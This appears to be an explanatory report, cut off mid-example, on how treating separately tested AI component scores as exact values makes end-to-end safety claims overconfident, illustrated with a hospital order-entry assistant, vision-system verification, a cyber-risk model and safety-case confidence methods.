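# Chaining separately evaluated AI components: do single-value capability estimates overstate confidence in end-to-end safety claims?

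## What does it mean to assess an AI system part by part?

A compound AI system produces its result through several interacting parts, such as models, search tools and programs that check outputs. One example is a customer-service assistant that looks up the refund policy, drafts a reply and runs the reply through a filter. The term excludes a single language model that answers from its own training. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the term to *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), a post from the AI research group at Berkeley. In that post, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components.

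A component is a part of an AI system that is evaluated separately. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the building blocks into AI models, algorithms (fixed logic that routes requests, combines results and enforces constraints) and tools such as databases or code execution. For an assessor, though, the boundaries between components depend on which parts are tested together. If a company always tests a model with its prompt, the two count as one component.

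### A hospital assistant

A hospital assistant might have three components. A transcriber turns the doctor's speech into text. A drafting model turns the text into orders for a drug and its dose, a blood test, and a follow-up visit. An order-entry tool then files the orders in the patient's record, where they wait for a clinician's approval. The assistant fails whenever the waiting orders differ from what the doctor asked for.

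All three components must work, which engineers call a series arrangement. If the transcriber writes "fifteen" as "fifty", even a flawless drafting model will produce the wrong dose. A later version of the example adds two output checkers. Either can stop a faulty order, so an error gets through only if both miss it.

The example is close to real practice. Many hospitals and clinics already use speech recognition and note summarisation during consultations, according to *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), which calls order extraction the natural next step. The competition it describes tested that step alone, on 100 consultations containing 255 orders. Entrants worked from transcripts, so their scores do not measure transcription. The best entry scored 81.8 out of 100 for finding the right set of orders, using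 models that are now well out of date. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) describes a belt-worn device that runs both steps. One model transcribes the consultation, and a small language model converts the transcript into draft orders for a clinician to sign.

### From a test score to a safety claim

A capability estimate is a measured value of how well or how often a component does something, such as a transcriber's success rate or a checker's miss rate. Suppose the transcriber gets 97 of 100 recorded consultations right. Its accuracy on those recordings is 97%, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on next month's consultations, and another hundred recordings might well have given 95% or 99%. *New Report*, on evaluation statistics, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized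 accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations. A safety claim nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because it usually covers cases outside the test set.

A point value is a single number used in place of a range or distribution of plausible values. The substitution tends to happen at a hand-off, where the result of one analysis becomes an input to the next. For example, the transcriber's supplier reports 97% with a margin of error, but an analyst at the hospital enters only 0.97 into a risk spreadsheet. The rest of the work is then a plug-in analysis, which treats an estimate from an earlier stage as if it were the known true value.

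Part-by-part assessment ends in an end-to-end safety claim, which is about the behaviour of the whole system and usually puts a failure rate below a stated limit. For the hospital assistant, the claim might be that no more than 5% of consultations lead to a wrong or missing order. Such a claim is often the top-level claim of a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for the most advanced models, which is that the probability of misuse causing more than a set number of deaths or dollars of damage is no more than some percentage.

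### Why assessors test the parts separately

An alternative is to run the whole assistant many times and count the failures, but this takes a lot of resources. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that end-to-end testing needs a deployed or nearly deployed environment, realistic inputs and a way to observe effects across several steps and outside services. The hospital would need a working copy of its records system, people to play doctor and patient, and someone to compare every filed order with what the doctor said. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, adds that one end-to-end run of a coding agent can take hours and yields little information, and that a failed run often doesn't show which component was at fault.

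In theory, testing components separately can take far fewer tests than testing the whole system. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) consider a program with *n* stages, each of which reads one new bit and one bit from the previous stage. Each stage has only four possible inputs, so 4*n* local tests are enough to establish what the whole program does. A tester who sees only the final output may need to try all 2ⁿ possible inputs to be certain, because later stages can mask an early fault on every input but one. With 20 stages, that is 80 tests against 1,048,576. This is an extreme case, and Golatkar and colleagues also prove that the total must include tests of compatibility between components, unless every combination of acceptable components makes an acceptable whole.

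Sometimes components can only be tested separately. The hospital may buy its transcriber from one firm, rent the drafting model from another and write the order-entry tool itself. Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, July 2026 wording). Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The paragraph does not specify whether test results should be shared as single numbers or ranges. Real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank.

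Components also change at different times. When a new version of the drafting model arrives, the hospital wants to retest only that model and keep its results for the transcriber. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, calls for evaluating every agent's prompt separately whenever a model or prompt changes, since a fault in an upstream agent can degrade the agents after it without raising an error. Lee and colleagues point out that outside suppliers can update their models without notice. The owner may therefore not know that a retest is due.

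Ray and Thakkar (2026) observe in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a failure affecting one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. A common way to demonstrate reliability is through an unbroken string of successes. The simplest assumption behind this approach is that every run has the same chance of failing (*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, 2024). On that assumption, it takes 2,995 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is about four months of machine time at an hour a run.

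Assessing components separately helps most when a failure requires several things to go wrong together. If each of two checkers misses 1 error in 100, a tester can estimate each miss rate from a manageable number of trials and multiply the two to get 1 in 10,000, without ever having seen both checkers miss the same error. The multiplication is valid only if the checkers miss errors independently, which is a strong assumption.

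Testing a system part by part works only if the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of its components and their specified interactions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states this condition but doubts that it holds for systems of many agents. Outputs that are valid individually can contradict each other when combined.

### What an assessor can know about a failure rate

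Suppose testers run a tool 200 times and it fails 4 times. The best single guess at its failure rate is 2%, but a tool with a true rate of 1% or 4% could also plausibly fail 4 times in 200. This uncertainty is expressed by a posterior, the probability distribution of an unknown after the analyst has taken the data into account. Here, most of the probability is near 2%, with a tail stretching past 5%.

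A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. If an analyst starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 95% credible interval after those 200 runs is about 0.8% to 5.0%. Given the data and that starting assumption, the analyst believes there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range.

How far such intervals can be trusted depends on their coverage, which is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true value. If a hundred teams each tested a different component and published a 95% interval, and only 80 of those intervals contained the true rate, the procedure would be overconfident. Ray and Thakkar require their own method, which estimates failure rates of ordinary programs, to produce narrow intervals that contain the true rate with a guaranteed probability. They note that either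 requirement is trivial alone, since a very wide interval always contains the true rate and a point estimate has no width.

Analysts also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the tool's true failure rate, which more test runs can reduce. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even when the true rates are known. If the hospital knew that the rate was exactly 2%, the next 50 uses would still have a 36% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of two or more. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces the names to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for a dice game.

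The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatory, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes machine-learning researchers for giving the two words several other meanings. The distinction is clear enough for component testing, where the rate is fixed but unknown and individual outcomes vary around it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables. If testers count wrong doses but never think of duplicate orders, no interval around the wrong-dose rate will reveal the omission.

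This matters for safety because a safety claim usually concerns a limit. Suppose the limit for the tool is 3%. An assessor who carries forward only the best estimate of 2% will record a pass, even though the posterior from the same 200 runs gives a 28% chance that the true rate is above 3%. Ray and Thakkar make the same point about an estimate above a limit, noting that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 does not by itself show how confidently anyone can conclude that the software has exceeded a bound of 0.001.

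The two percentages in the tool's case are easy to confuse. The 3% describes how often the tool may fail, and the 28% describes how much the assessor still does not know. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and records show that such predictions come true 19 times in 20. That 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is and is separate from the forecast itself.

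### Two things called uncertainty propagation

Engineers of compound AI systems already use "uncertainty propagation", mostly for something that happens while a system is running. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an uncertainty signal as any measured or recorded quantity that a downstream consumer treats as evidence of uncertainty. In the paper's terms, a signal propagates when it crosses a boundary where its scope, form, consumer or role in a decision changes.

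Their main example is an office assistant that answers policy questions. An employee asks whether the rules allow buying a laptop for a contractor. The system retrieves policy passages, detects that they contain little about contractors, and uses this to decide whether to search again. The language model drafts an answer, and the system converts the model's internal confidence into a form it can act on. If support for the answer stays weak, the system warns the employee and recommends human review. In the hospital assistant, the transcriber's low confidence in the word "fifteen" during one consultation could similarly prompt the drafting model to ask the doctor to repeat the dose.

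An assessor's uncertainty about a component differs from the uncertainty the component reports about its own output. Nobody knows the transcriber's true failure rate, because testers have run it a limited number of times, and that uncertainty affects every consultation. It enters the claim about the whole system when the assessor combines the components' failure rates, perhaps months before the first patient. Even if a transcriber flagged its doubtful words perfectly, the assessor's estimate of its failure rate could still be based on only thirty recordings.

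Xia and colleagues sort signals by where they end up: inside a single request to a model, among the system's technical components, or outside the system with users, organisations and auditors. The last group includes documented uncertainty that organisations use as evidence when they approve a system, and Xia and colleagues want this uncertainty to limit what anyone may claim. They warn that a checker's score for one step could later be reused as if it applied to the whole system. They find little research on signals outside the system, and they list as an open problem the formal conditions under which uncertainty stays well calibrated when it is combined across components.

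The theory is more developed for failure rates estimated from test data, because statisticians have long had to join separately fitted models, using Markov melding and other methods. Whether a safety claim is overconfident depends on the assessor's uncertainty about those rates, and the rest of this report is about that kind of uncertainty.

Suppose an assessor takes one capability estimate for each component of the hospital assistant, treats each as exact, and chains them into a system failure rate. Any interval around that rate comes only from the last stage of the analysis. Is the interval too narrow, so that a nominal 95% interval contains the true failure rate less than 95% of the time? And would the central estimate be too high or too low even if the interval had the right width?

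## Where do AI safety assessments pass on single values?

Several published methods use a measurement of one component, or a judgment about one claim, to draw a conclusion about a whole system. Some use single values throughout, others give most quantities a range but fix one, and a few use ranges throughout. The link from component to system is clearest in machines that steer by camera, where a component's test results are used directly to calculate a probability of failure.

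### From camera errors to system failures

Testers can run a self-driving car's vision model on labelled pictures and record the results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each answer for each kind of object. The table describes only the vision model, so to learn whether the car will stop in time, an engineer has to combine it with the rules that control the brakes.

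*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses a confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a system meets a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The method combines the matrix and the requirement with a controller, the vehicle's starting state, and the true state of its surroundings to build a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with a fixed probability for each move. Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the system meets the requirement. Existing checkers can handle chains with billions of states.

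Suppose a vision model misses 10 of 200 pedestrians in testing. The car gets two looks at a pedestrian before it must brake, and it brakes if either look succeeds. Using the single value of 5% as the miss rate for each look gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 25 failures in 10,000 encounters. But a standard 95% confidence interval for 10 misses in 200 runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%, and squaring those limits gives about 6 and 81 failures in 10,000. The two looks are also unlikely to fail independently, since a pedestrian who is hard to see in one picture is probably hard to see in the next.

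The 2021 paper defines its problem as computing one probability from a given confusion matrix. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) warns that estimates taken from a confusion matrix have no statistical guarantee and could be far from the true probabilities. It therefore tries a tool called FACT, which treats each probability in the chain as unknown and uses the number of observations behind it. FACT returns a confidence interval for the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. In the pedestrian example, it would account for the 5% having come from 200 pictures rather than 20,000.

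*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) puts the ranges into the system model, an interval Markov decision process, whose transitions have ranges of probability instead of single values. Suppose the vision system gave a particular answer *n* times in *m* tests with the same true state. The range for that answer's probability runs from the α/(2*N*) quantile of Beta(*n*, *m* − *n* + 1) to the 1 − α/(2*N*) quantile of Beta(*n* + 1, *m* − *n*). Here α is the permitted chance of error, *N* is the number of possible answers, and Beta is a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. With *N* = 1, this is the standard interval from the pedestrian example. A larger *N* widens each interval, so that the intervals for one true state are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α.

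Engineers can therefore already carry this kind of uncertainty from component to system. Any confusion matrix contains the data they need, as long as the supplier passes on the counts and not just the percentages.

### A cyber-risk model with one fixed input

In December 2025, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the first systematic attempts to turn AI benchmark scores into an estimate of harm. The team modelled nine scenarios in which attackers use AI, from amateur fraud to espionage by a leading state.

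Each scenario estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For the attacker, the steps of an attack are in series, meaning that all of them must work. The model therefore calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probability of each step, given that the previous step succeeded.

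No data directly link a benchmark score to these factors, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgment. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They imagined an AI that could solve a particular task, and every easier task in the same set, from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of computer-security problems. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

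For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional specialists with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues then fitted a distribution to each answer, using beta distributions for probabilities and a related distribution, PERT, for quantities such as the number of attackers. The mean of a PERT distribution is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum. If an expert's distribution runs from 10 to 150 attackers and peaks at 20, its mean is 40, twice the most likely value. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, and Murray and colleagues warn that combining such guesses directly is statistically unsound.

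A Monte Carlo simulation turned these distributions into a distribution of total loss by repeatedly drawing random values and recalculating the loss. Each draw took the values for every factor from one randomly chosen expert, to preserve the correlations among that expert's answers.

With the human experts' answers, the mean risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values because a minority of very large values pulled it up. Reporting only the median would have understated the expected loss. All four factors contributed about equally to the spread in the nine scenarios.

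By contrast, the published runs with AI fix the AI's capability at one of two levels, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI can complete. The "state of the art" level is based on benchmark scores as of October 2025, which are out of date because much stronger models now exist. The "saturated" level means that the AI can solve the hardest of the selected tasks. The model also accepts a distribution for this input, which could reflect uncertainty about an AI's ability or a mixture of AIs.

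Converting test results into a "state of the art" level loses a lot of information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer could run. Murray and colleagues assumed it would have failed the five remaining tasks, which lowered the score to 48%. They also assumed that the tasks it could solve were the easiest 48%. They tried two other ways of converting the score and got nearly the same level each time.

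The team used a stranger conversion for BountyBench. The best AI they knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. They also note that the AI had three tries at each task, which overstates its ability, and that the leaderboard lacked newer models, which probably understates what the best AI could do.

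It is reasonable to fix the capability at a single value when asking what would happen if attackers had an AI of that strength. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the general method, aims to support conditional claims, such as that if a model scores above some level, there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. The score is a condition of the claim, so the 90% does not need to cover uncertainty about the score. But anyone who applies the claim to a particular model has to add that uncertainty back, including any errors in the benchmark score. The companion paper's own principle is to estimate each parameter with a most likely value and a confidence interval instead of a point value.

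The ranges that the model does carry forward are only as reliable as the people or programs that supplied them. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of that in the human version. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty.

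State-of-the-art AI raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios but appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. When a lopsided range loses its long upper tail, its mean falls, even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent drop in risk in those two scenarios may therefore have come from a change in how much uncertainty the estimates expressed.

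The human experts' ranges have problems too. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure of it and to give a wider range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the others and the width of their range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts may have been systematically over- or underconfident. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

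Other risk models use coarser inputs. The companion paper describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that misuse leads to harm. Its inputs are bands that span orders of magnitude, not precise values.

### Confidence numbers in safety cases

A safety case can also pass numbers upward, but these often express the assessor's confidence in a claim rather than a component's failure rate. Barrett and colleagues worked through an example using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

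The example is a small piece of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its claim is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five days, and shutdown follows within one more day. Each subclaim has some evidence and a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For example, a shutdown drill must have resembled real conditions. A final side-claim is that no delays occur between the three activities, which brings the total to seven numbers.

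Barrett and colleagues assigned the seven claims hypothetical confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17 in the overall claim. The alternative sum-of-doubts method adds up the assessor's doubts about each claim and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 1.5, so the result is negative and is set to zero. This is a lower bound that holds even when the claims depend on one another. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims.

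Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high values. Some claims are about future events, and it is hard to say how reliably a monitoring system will catch new kinds of attack. The claims may also depend on each other, since the same team and budget could be responsible for both monitoring and shutdown. A full safety case would have many more than seven parts, and under both methods every additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case scores worse. The paper also cites 19 interviews with practitioners, in which 13 people had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

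The numbers may be more useful for comparisons. In the example, answering a reviewer's objection that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Answering the objection that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. If both took similar effort, the team would do better to start with the first, even if nobody trusts the 0.17.

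A single number simplifies less when it is an assessor's probability that a claim is true than when it is a failure rate. An assessor who is 60% sure of a claim is already expressing uncertainty, whereas a 5% miss rate doesn't show how many tests produced it. If the claims were independent, multiplying the assessor's probabilities would be correct. But the probabilities leave out their basis, so a 0.9 from a thousand tests and a 0.9 from a hunch have the same effect on the result.

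### The dispute over calculated confidence

The main critique of such calculations predates the current interest in AI safety cases. In a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and found that nine could produce implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example did not suit the test. A journal version appeared in *Safety Science* in 2017.

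Strong evidence about many hazards can hide weak evidence about one. In one of the NASA report's examples, a system has 21 hazards, and its overall safety claim scores 0.80 under a method that rates support from 0 to 1. When Graydon and Holloway cut the support for the claim about one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, and the overall score dropped to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence stayed the same.

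In another example, two systems have the same failure frequencies and the same severities, but the worst failure is among the rarest in one system and the most common in the other. Their risks therefore differ by a factor of at least 100,000. A method that summarises frequency and severity separately before combining them gives both systems the same safety rating. Using a full distribution for each quantity does not help, because the two distributions still don't show which severity goes with which frequency.

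A third method was barely sensitive to a crucial input. The example was an argument that a system was safe because its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods gave accurate answers in practice. One had been tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, and another in a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it. The NASA report concludes that nobody should rely on one of these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system without strong and direct evidence that it is accurate. Reproducible answers would not be enough, because a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly reproducible. The same point applies to Barrett and colleagues, who propose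 taking confidence values from language models acting as a panel of experts, partly because others could reproduce the results.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who developed Assurance 2.0, replied in December 2025 in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They say that most of the implausible results arise because the methods calculate confidence without first checking that the argument is sound. In Assurance 2.0, the assessment would stop at a claim with almost no support, before anyone calculated confidence. They also present a new method, which gives more sensible answers in the hazard-list example. It multiplies confidence that the engineers eliminated the listed hazards by confidence that the list is complete. If the first figure is 90%, the result is 76.5% when the second is 85%, and 89.9% when the second is 99.9%.

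Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on relabelling. If an assessor has 95% confidence in one subclaim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large campaign. That is true, but their defence works only if assessors lower their numbers by about the right amount when they split a claim.

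In their reply, Bloomfield and Rushby also accept some of the criticism. They no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts methods for general use, because both produce very low values that hardly depend on how the argument is structured. Barrett and colleagues used these methods, so the 99.3% requirement is partly a result of the method and might not apply to an argument in which several kinds of evidence support the same claim. The new method distinguishes such arguments and allows confidence in them to rise from one level to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples by reasoning about them, whereas the NASA report called for controlled experiments or historical studies.

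Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to include doubt about an argument in the final risk estimate. Let *P* be the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ the risk if it is, and *R*₂ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂. Suppose an argument supports a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the assessor is 95% confident in the argument, and the failure rate would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Passing on only the 1 in 10,000 figure would understate the risk about sixfold.

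### What developers and certifiers do

None of these works describes a regulator or certification body approving an AI system because of a chained component score. They propose methods and try them on examples, and most warn against heavier use. Bloomfield and Rushby, for instance, would use calculated confidence only to supplement logical review and a search for objections.

AI companies' safety frameworks typically use scores more simply, comparing them with a limit without needing to multiply them. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as a set of if-then rules, under which a company adds safeguards when a model's test results cross a capability threshold. A single value can still mislead here, as it did for the tool with the 3% limit. The rules also don't measure risk itself, so they cannot show how much a safeguard reduces it.

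The frameworks also barely covered how components work together, at least in their early versions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that when engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, they generally add another to compensate, such as a guard that checks outputs while the system runs. None of the corporate or national frameworks examined in the paper mentioned this approach. They relied instead on weaker measures, such as having testers attack the model and then adjusting it.

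Regulation may increase demand for calculations about whole chains of events. Murray and colleagues say the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic risk modelling. They designed their method to cover all the risks the Code calls systemic: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Aviation has much longer experience of certifying systems made of many parts. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately and considers it only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. They explain that the hazards are in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing where and how it will operate.

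## What is lost when an estimate is treated as known?

A museum curator wants to know the weight of a diamond that must stay in its display case. The scale reads 205.0 grams for the two together. Measurements of similar cases suggest that this one weighs 200.0 grams, so the curator estimates the diamond's weight at 5.0 grams. Both the scale reading and the estimate for the case could be slightly wrong, but a curator who treats the case's weight as known will allow only for errors in the scale. This example simplifies a problem from *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (Hutchings, Rumsey and colleagues, 2024), in which the curator also weighs the diamond alone.

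Suppose the scale's errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.4 grams, and the uncertainty about the case has a standard deviation of 0.3 grams. When two errors are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add. The variance for the diamond is therefore 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and its standard deviation is 0.5 grams. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, from about 4.0 to 6.0 grams. A curator who ignores the uncertainty about the case will use 0.4 instead of 0.5 and report 4.2 to 5.8 grams. Intervals calculated that way contain the true weight only about 88% of the time.

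Weighing the case and diamond repeatedly makes the plug-in interval's coverage worse. If the curator averages 16 readings, the scale's error falls to 0.1 grams, and the plug-in interval shrinks to 4.8 to 5.2 grams. But averaging cannot remove an error in the assumed weight of the case, because that error is the same in every reading. The correct standard deviation is still 0.32 grams, so the plug-in interval contains the true weight only about 46% of the time. An assessor can make the same mistake by testing the last component of an AI system thousands of times while relying on an upstream score from thirty recordings.

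Let *a* be the weight of the case and *b* the weight of the diamond. The first measurement, *Y*₁, is of *a* and has variance *s*₁². The second, *Y*₂, is of *a* + *b* and has variance *s*₂². The priors are flat, so the analyst starts by treating all values of *a* and *b* as equally likely. Since *b* could be anything, *Y*₂ contains no information about *a*, and the posterior for *a* is a normal distribution centred on *Y*₁ with variance *s*₁². If *a* were known, the posterior for *b* would be centred on *Y*₂ − *a* with variance *s*₂². Averaging over the posterior for *a* gives a posterior for *b* centred on *Y*₂ − *Y*₁ with variance *s*₁² + *s*₂².

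The plug-in analysis sets *a* equal to *Y*₁. This leaves the centre unchanged but reduces the variance to *s*₂². The coverage of its 95% interval depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. It is 92% when *s*₁ is half of *s*₂, 83% when they are equal, and 62% when *s*₁ is twice *s*₂.

### The missing term

The same accounting applies to any result *Q* that depends on an upstream quantity *θ*, such as a component's failure rate. If *θ* were known, *Q* would have mean *m*(*θ*) and variance *v*(*θ*).

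The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. At a fixed value of *θ*, rearranging this gives

E[*Q*² | *θ*] = *v*(*θ*) + *m*(*θ*)²

where E stands for the mean. Averaging both sides over the plausible values of *θ* gives E[*Q*²] = E[*v*(*θ*)] + E[*m*(*θ*)²]. The overall mean of *Q* is E[*m*(*θ*)], and subtracting its square leaves

Var(*Q*) = E[*v*(*θ*)] + E[*m*(*θ*)²] − (E[*m*(*θ*)])² = E[*v*(*θ*)] + Var(*m*(*θ*))

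This is the law of total variance. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of *θ*. The second measures how much the answer varies across plausible values of *θ*. A plug-in analyst reports *v* at a single estimate of *θ*, using it in place of the first term and leaving out the second.

The size of the second term depends on how sensitive the answer is to *θ*. If *m*(*θ*) is close to a straight line over the plausible range, the term is approximately the slope squared times the variance of *θ*. In the curator's problem, every extra gram for the case means one gram less for the diamond, so the slope is −1 and the term is the full 0.09. With a slope of 0.1, the term would be only a hundredth of that, so even a poorly known input can be harmless if the answer barely depends on it. Hutchings and colleagues note that the plug-in approach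 understates uncertainty and that its result can be sensitive to the value plugged in. Both problems are worse when the slope is steep.

Plug-in intervals are usually too narrow, but the law of total variance does not imply that they always are. An interval is too wide if the variance at the chosen value of *θ* exceeds the average variance by more than the missing second term. Suppose the curator has forgotten which of two scales produced a reading. There is a 60% chance that it was the old scale, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and a 40% chance that it was the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams. Both scales are right on average, so the second term is zero. Assuming that the old scale was used gives a variance of 1, but the correct variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604. The plug-in interval is about 29% too wide.

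### When the central estimate moves too

The two analyses of the diamond agree on 5.0 grams because the relation between the two weights is a straight line. If the relation is curved, plugging in an estimate can also shift the answer.

If every failure rate was equally likely at the start, the tool that failed 4 times in 200 runs has a posterior mean failure rate of 5/202, or about 2.5%. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many times, on average, it can use the tool per failure. For a known failure rate *θ*, the answer is 1/*θ*, so the mean rate gives about 40 uses. If the true rate were one percentage point lower, the answer would be 67, and if it were one point higher, 29. The increase of 27 is much larger than the decrease of 11, so uncertainty about the rate raises the average above 40.

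A second-order expansion estimates the shift. Write *g*(*θ*) for the curved relation and *μ* for the mean of *θ*. Near *μ*,

*g*(*θ*) ≈ *g*(*μ*) + *g*′(*μ*)(*θ* − *μ*) + ½*g*″(*μ*)(*θ* − *μ*)²

where *g*′ is the slope and *g*″ the curvature. When the analyst averages over *θ*, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from the mean cancel out. The average of (*θ* − *μ*)² is the variance, so

E[*g*(*θ*)] ≈ *g*(*μ*) + ½*g*″(*μ*)Var(*θ*)

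For the tool, the extra term is 7.8 uses, which raises the estimate from 40.4 to 48.2. This is still below the exact answer of 50.25 because the expansion ignores finer details of the curve. The plug-in figure of 40.4 therefore makes the tool look worse than it should. If the relation curved downward, the plug-in figure would make the tool look better than it should.

More testing reduces the shift faster than it reduces the spread. Ten times as many runs cut the variance of *θ*, and with it the shift, about tenfold, but cut the standard deviation only about threefold. With large test sets, an interval that is too narrow is therefore usually a bigger problem than a shifted central estimate.

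### Three components that each pass 98 tests in 100

Suppose the hospital assistant's transcriber, drafting model and order-entry tool each pass 98 of 100 tests. Multiplying the three pass rates gives 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.941, so the assistant appears to fail in 5.9% of consultations. This exceeds the 5% limit in the earlier example, so suppose the hospital would accept 10%. An assessor who treats the three scores as exact will conclude that the assistant is well within that limit.

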